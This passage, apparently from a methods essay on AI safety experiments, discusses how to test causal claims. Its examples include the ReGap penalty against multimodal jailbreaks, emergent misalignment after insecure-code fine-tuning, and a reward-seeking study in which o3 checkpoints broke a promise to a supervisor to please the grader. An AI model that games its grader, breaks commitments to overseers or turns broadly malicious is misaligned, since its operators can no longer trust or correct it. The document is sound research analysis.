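The function sgn is 1 for an increase and −1 for a decrease. A pair contributes 0 to the average if both quantities move the same way and 1 if they move in opposite ways. The sign-error is therefore the share of pairs in which the measure moved in the wrong direction, so guessing gives 0.5. In practice, the researchers gave more weight to pairs with a larger difference in $G$. They trained each network with ten random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training, and so had 100 pairs for every change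 of setting.

They evaluated 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs, and every measure had a sign-error of 1 for at least one change. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, but all of them had trouble predicting the effects of changes in depth and width. Many changes also had no clear effect to predict. Of 4,000 changes in width, only 328 altered generalization by more than the noise between seeds.

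For a safety study, $C$ would be an internal measurement and $G$ the unsafe rate. The sign-error alone would not establish whether the measurement affects the unsafe rate. It could be 1 even if the measurement has an effect, because adding layers, for example, might raise a harmful quantity but make the model safer overall in another way. It could be 0 without any such effect, because the setting could change both quantities separately. But a developer who trains models to lower the measurement is relying on the unsafe rate to fall too, and comparisons like these show which ways of lowering the measurement are likely to achieve that.

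Even a measure that does well on such tests can change for reasons unrelated to generalization. Path norm, which summarises the size of the weights along every route through a network, correlated with generalization for all seven settings in the study by Jiang and colleagues. In *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained the same image classifier with two standard optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights. The path norm started at around 100,000 and fell as the training set grew with one optimiser, but was around 0.1 with no steady trend with the other, at the same learning rate. The choice of optimiser barely changed the classifier's error on new images.

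### Training a model to have a smaller modality gap

Yang and colleagues went on from their correlation between the modality gap and unsafe rates to train models with a smaller gap. Their method, ReGap, adds a penalty to the loss in pretraining:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting captions. The second is the average squared distance between the image tokens and the text tokens of the same example, measured where they enter the language model. The researchers did not use MIR as the penalty because it is slow to compute and numerically unstable. Early in training, they set $\alpha$ to the ratio of the two losses so that neither dominates. If the caption loss were 4 and the average squared distance 800, $\alpha$ would be 0.005. They then fine-tuned the model without the penalty.

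The table shows the unsafe rates of LLaVA-7B-LoRA on seven sets of prompts. It also includes MoCa, an earlier method that brings images and text closer together by adding trainable modules to every layer.

| Prompts | Ordinary training | ReGap | MoCa | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES, generated images | 68.1% | 63.2% | 66.9% | 26.1% |
| HADES, adversarial images | 59.1% | 48.0% | 59.1% | 26.1% |
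| HADES, Google images | 68.3% | 52.0% | 50.8% | 26.1% |
| MM-SafetyBench, pictures | 31.4% | 29.8% | 31.2% | 2.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench, typography | 30.4% | 25.9% | 29.0% | 2.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench, both | 36.4% | 36.4% | 38.9% | 2.6% |
| FigStep | 59.0% | 58.8% | 60.2% | 0.5% |
| Average | 50.4% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 12.4% |

ReGap also lowered ShareGPT4V's average from 39.5% to 30.6%. MiniGPT-4's fell from 54.4% to 30.1%, though that average covers only the three HADES sets. The unsafe rate fell in 16 of the 17 comparisons across the three models and stayed the same in the other. This is much better evidence than a correlation across five released models.

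The benefit varied a lot. ReGap cut LLaVA's unsafe rate by 16.3 points with Google images but by only 0.2 points on FigStep, where the harmful content is in the image and the accompanying text is harmless. It cut ShareGPT4V's unsafe rate on FigStep by 11.8 points. A claim that a smaller gap makes models safer needs to specify the kind of prompt and probably the model too.

### Did the smaller gap make the models safer?

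The experiment supports the claim that adding the penalty makes these models safer. The penalty may do so by shrinking the gap, which would be an indirect effect, but it could have worked in other ways.

The model may simply have made less use of the image. It would then behave more like a text-only model, which refuses more often. Yang and colleagues tested LLaVA on ten ordinary benchmarks, and its scores fell slightly on eight of them with ReGap. The largest drop, from 58.2 to 55.6, was on questions that require reading text in a picture. But the score rose from 32.6 to 35.2 on MMStar, which concentrates on questions that can't be answered without the image. The published averages, 49.6 without ReGap and 48.5 with it, don't match the ten scores, which average about 47.1 and 46.5, but the loss is small on either set of figures.

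LLaVA's result on FigStep also counts against this explanation, because a model that ignored images would find nothing harmful to answer in that test, and its unsafe rate should have dropped sharply. The explanation is harder to dismiss for ShareGPT4V and MiniGPT-4, because the researchers checked those models' answers by hand but published no benchmark scores for them. With adversarial images, MiniGPT-4's unsafe rate fell from 59.5% to 14.8%, well below Vicuna-7B's text-only rate of 26.1%. MiniGPT-4 is also built on a version of Vicuna, and removing the gap should at best restore the text-only rate, so something else probably contributed to this drop.

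For LLaVA, the gap shrank far more than the unsafe rate did. If the unexplained label "US" in the published MIR values refers to the ReGap version of LLaVA-7B-LoRA, MIR after fine-tuning fell from 3.81 to 1.85. MIR is a logarithm, so if it is a natural logarithm, the underlying distance fell by a factor of about seven. ReGap removed only 5.6 of the 38 points that separate LLaVA's average unsafe rate from the text-only model's, or about 15%. With Google images, it removed 39% of the difference. Either the gap accounts for less than half of the harm from images, or most of the benefit would come only from closing the last part of the gap.

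Applying the penalty elsewhere gave weaker results:

| Where the penalty applied | Google images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.3% | 68.1% |
| Input to the language model | 52.0% | 63.2% |
| First three layers | 63.2% | 70.6% |
| Last layer | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| Input, during fine-tuning instead | 67.0% | 65.2% |

With the generated images, penalising distance in the deeper layers made LLaVA slightly less safe than using no penalty. This would be strong evidence against the gap as a cause if the gap had shrunk as much in those runs, but the study doesn't report how large it was. MoCa did as well as ReGap with Google images but made no difference with adversarial ones, which is hard to explain if both methods work only through the size of the gap. The study doesn't report MoCa's MIR either, so it's unclear whether MoCa closed the gap less than ReGap did.

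Jiang and colleagues give general reasons for caution in experiments that add a measure to the loss. The penalty can make training harder in unexpected ways, so a failure may reflect poor optimisation. Ordinary training may also limit the measured quantity already, so penalising it further would change little even if the quantity mattered. Both warnings apply to the deeper layers, where the small projector had to reduce distances that arise inside a frozen language model.

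The ReGap penalty at the input may have made the model safer by shortening the image tokens rather than by moving them closer to text tokens. Image tokens in LLaVA lie very far from text tokens, so pulling them closer probably also shortens them as vectors, and shorter vectors might disturb the language model less whatever their direction. Researchers could test this by training one model with a penalty on length alone and another with the ReGap penalty, then comparing their unsafe rates. If the two were equally safe, closeness to text would not be needed to explain the improvement.

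### Changing the fine-tuning data

The effects of changing training data can be easier to interpret, because researchers can write a control dataset that differs from the original in almost nothing but the suspected cause. Betley and colleagues (2025), who discovered emergent misalignment, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

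*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two controls from the insecure-code experiments. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause broad misalignment, so training on code is not enough to cause it. Fine-tuning on insecure code did not cause it either when the prompts presented the code as educational. The model in that control still learned to write vulnerable code, so the vulnerabilities alone can't be the cause, and the apparent purpose of the code must matter too. A comparison of released models could hardly have separated the effect of the vulnerabilities from the effect of their apparent purpose.

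In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues extended the experiment to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each kind of answer with three random seeds. Training on wrong answers in any subject made the model broadly misaligned, and training on correct answers did not. The result was similar for a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the effect does not depend on weakening a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

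The wrong answers came from a model instructed to be wrong, so GPT-4o could have simply copied a malicious style from them. To test this, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score. Rewarding o3-mini for inaccurate answers also produced misalignment in many cases. A score carries much less information than a written example, so copying is an unlikely explanation.

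They then looked for a cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 2.1 million features and selected 1,000 that had become more active in the misaligned models. Steering the original model towards one of these, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, produced misaligned answers, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers. They therefore had experimental evidence that the training data affected the feature and that the feature affected behaviour. They picked the feature partly because steering with it worked well, so these results may exaggerate its importance.

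A feature that becomes active in misaligned models may describe their behaviour rather than cause it. To guard against this, researchers in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* extracted their persona direction before training any misaligned model. The paper also criticises earlier work for interpreting similarities between training checkpoints without comparing them with a random baseline.

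### From a correlation to a training experiment

Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors started from a correlation and then tested it by training. A persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait, such as sycophancy, and when it doesn't. The researchers fine-tuned the same starting models on many datasets. Models that fine-tuning had moved further along a vector tended to show its trait more strongly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers this work among the methods for shaping a model's character.

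Each model in this comparison came from a known starting point, so differences between developers or families can't explain the correlation. But the dataset might have produced the shift and the trait separately. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned on the same dataset while adding the persona vector to the activations throughout, which they call preventative steering. The finished models showed less of the trait.

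Steering a model towards a trait during training can protect it from acquiring that trait, probably because the steering already supplies the shift that the data would otherwise teach. Training then changes the weights less, so when the steering stops, the model is closer to its original state than it would otherwise be. If training also compensates for steering in the opposite direction, that would explain why, in the persona-subspace experiments, steering a model away from the misaligned persona during full fine-tuning left it more misaligned. The effect of steering along a direction while a model runs is therefore a poor guide to its effect during training.

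Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that similarity between the internal representations of 20 open models predicted shared weaknesses. They also found that training models to have more similar representations increased their shared weaknesses.

### Filtering the pretraining data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied the method to pretraining, an earlier and much more expensive stage. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test whether removing certain documents would leave a model without knowledge relevant to biological weapons. One model was trained on the unfiltered data. For the others, a filter removed every pretraining document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents.

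Filtering leaves less text, and a model trained on less text may do worse at everything. The researchers therefore repeated some of the remaining documents for the filtered models, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering by word list also removes harmless biology text. In one version, they used a classifier during the last part of training to keep harmless documents that contained listed terms, so that the amount of scientific text stayed similar.

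The filtered models scored at about chance on one form of the test for dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Most of the benefit remained after fine-tuning on relevant text for up to 10,000 steps. But when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, the filtered models used it about as readily as the unfiltered model did. The experiment therefore shows that filtering affects what a model knows, but not that it makes a model less willing to help with something harmful.

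The study also illustrates how training can affect a test score without affecting the property the test is meant to measure. O'Brien and colleagues found that the longest of the four answers was correct 46% of the time on their main benchmark, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added documents with false information about biological threats to the training data, expecting this to reduce the models' scores further, but it often raised them. They suspect that the false documents made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

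### Changing a model's beliefs at different stages of training

Reinforcement learning may teach a model to do what its developers want or to do whatever it believes will be rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave alike. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished them by changing what models believe about the grader.

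One experiment used checkpoints from a single training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. Two copies of each checkpoint were fine-tuned on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing a task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by using it.

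| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers swapped both preferences because changing only the grader's would have left the result ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style might infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. Models reasoned this way in preliminary experiments. Giving the grader and the leadership opposite preferences removes that explanation.

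The second copy is also needed to separate the effect of the belief from the side effects of fine-tuning. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original level, probably because both discuss honesty at length. If the researchers had trained only the copy whose grader rewards honesty, they would have credited the whole drop to that belief. Comparing the two copies removes the effects that both sets of documents share.

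In a larger experiment, Højmark and colleagues used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. With three choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions for each pair, they needed $3 \times 6 \times 2 = 36$ fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Across four checkpoints, the models increasingly followed the grader when its preference conflicted with another authority's. The results changed comparatively little for conflicts between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, so later checkpoints were not just better at absorbing documents of any kind.

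The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained themselves, each to please a particular authority, so they knew the correct answer for each model. The method identified the right authority in most cases. The main exception was the model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of the four tests.

Within each checkpoint, this is a controlled experiment on the effect of a belief. The comparison between checkpoints is weaker, because a late checkpoint differs from an early one in everything that the training between them changed, including its abilities and the length of its reasoning. The researchers examined several such differences and concluded that none adequately explained the trend. But all four checkpoints come from a single run, and nobody trained a matching model without reinforcement learning.

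The same design could help determine whether evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is being tested, changes how safely the model behaves. Researchers could teach two copies of a model opposite beliefs about which situations are tests, then compare how often each behaves unsafely on identical prompts. When Heidari and colleagues steered models, they measured only how much the models talked about being tested, not how honest or safe their answers were.

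### Repeating runs with different random seeds

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different models, because the seed determines things like the order of the examples. A study that trains one model per condition can't distinguish this variation from the effect of its intervention. Yang and colleagues report one result for each condition, with no error bars and no mention of repeated seeds. With 750 prompts, sampling error in the prompts can't plausibly explain a fall from 68.3% to 52.0%. But the variation between training runs could be much larger, and testing more prompts would not reveal it.

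If runs with the same settings have unsafe rates with a standard deviation of $s$, and researchers train $k$ models per condition, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

If $s$ is 3 percentage points, the standard error with one run per condition is 4.2 points, so ReGap's average improvement of 5.6 points in LLaVA could easily be chance. With five runs per condition, the standard error would be 1.9 points, and the same improvement would be convincing. A single run per condition gives no way to estimate the true value of $s$. The improvements in ShareGPT4V and MiniGPT-4 partly make up for this, because chance would have to produce an improvement in all three models.

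With equal groups, a two-sided permutation test needs at least four runs per condition to reach p < 0.05. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if every treated model is safer than every control, the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Eight runs can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the p-value can be as low as 2/70, or about 0.03. Three runs per condition can still be enough when a study repeats the comparison in several settings, as Wang and colleagues did with nine kinds of training data.

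In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) show how much results can differ between two seeds. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. A judge scored each model's answers for alignment on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points worse the insecure-code version scored, for the five models with a significant effect on at least one seed. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

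| Model | Parameters | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

For three of the five models, a researcher who used only seed 100 would have reported no significant effect. Schreiber and Goldstein count emergent misalignment as consistent only if it is significant with both seeds, which leaves two of the 12 models. That count depends heavily on the threshold. Llama-3.1-70B's average effect of 1.53 points is larger than Qwen3-235B's 1.12, but only Qwen3-235B qualifies. The significance tests use a model's responses as the data points, so they show that two particular finished models differ, but two runs per condition provide little evidence about what a third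 run would do.

### Cost and scale

According to Lambert, training a leading language model can take tens to hundreds of people and millions of dollars in data and computing. Few researchers could train such a model twice to test one hypothesis, and almost none could do it ten times. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering the data once took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, and the filter's classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training did. The study's error bars come from repeating the tests and the fine-tuning, which take far less computing than pretraining.

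Many safety questions concern stages of training that need less compute. ReGap changes only the training of the projector, and Yang and colleagues used eight GPUs for pretraining and four for fine-tuning. Many laboratories could realistically repeat such an experiment with several seeds. Researchers can also learn more from each run by varying two factors in the same experiment. Testing two sizes of modality gap with each of two sets of fine-tuning data, using four seeds per combination, would take 16 runs. Researchers could then measure the effect of each factor by comparing eight runs with the other eight, and could also check whether a smaller gap helps only with certain fine-tuning data.

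Using smaller models saves more money, but the result may not carry over to larger ones. When Schreiber and Goldstein tested for emergent misalignment, training on insecure code had no significant effect on models with fewer than 30 billion parameters with either seed, but the same data had a large effect on DeepSeek-V3.1. A laboratory that could afford only an 8-billion-parameter model might have concluded that training on insecure code is harmless.

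Across the researchers' 13 models, including GPT-4o, the size of the effect had a correlation of 0.67 with the number of parameters (p = 0.012). The researchers can identify the effect of the fine-tuning data because they chose it for each model. The correlation with model size needs the same caution as any other cross-model correlation, because they did not choose the models' sizes and the larger models also differ from the smaller ones in developer, architecture and earlier training. Two of the largest are versions of the same DeepSeek model, and the size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate.

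The length of training also affects the result. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and found that models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40 and was still no less aligned than its secure-code control. Stopping the experiment there would have shown no effect of insecure code on alignment, although the full run showed a large one.
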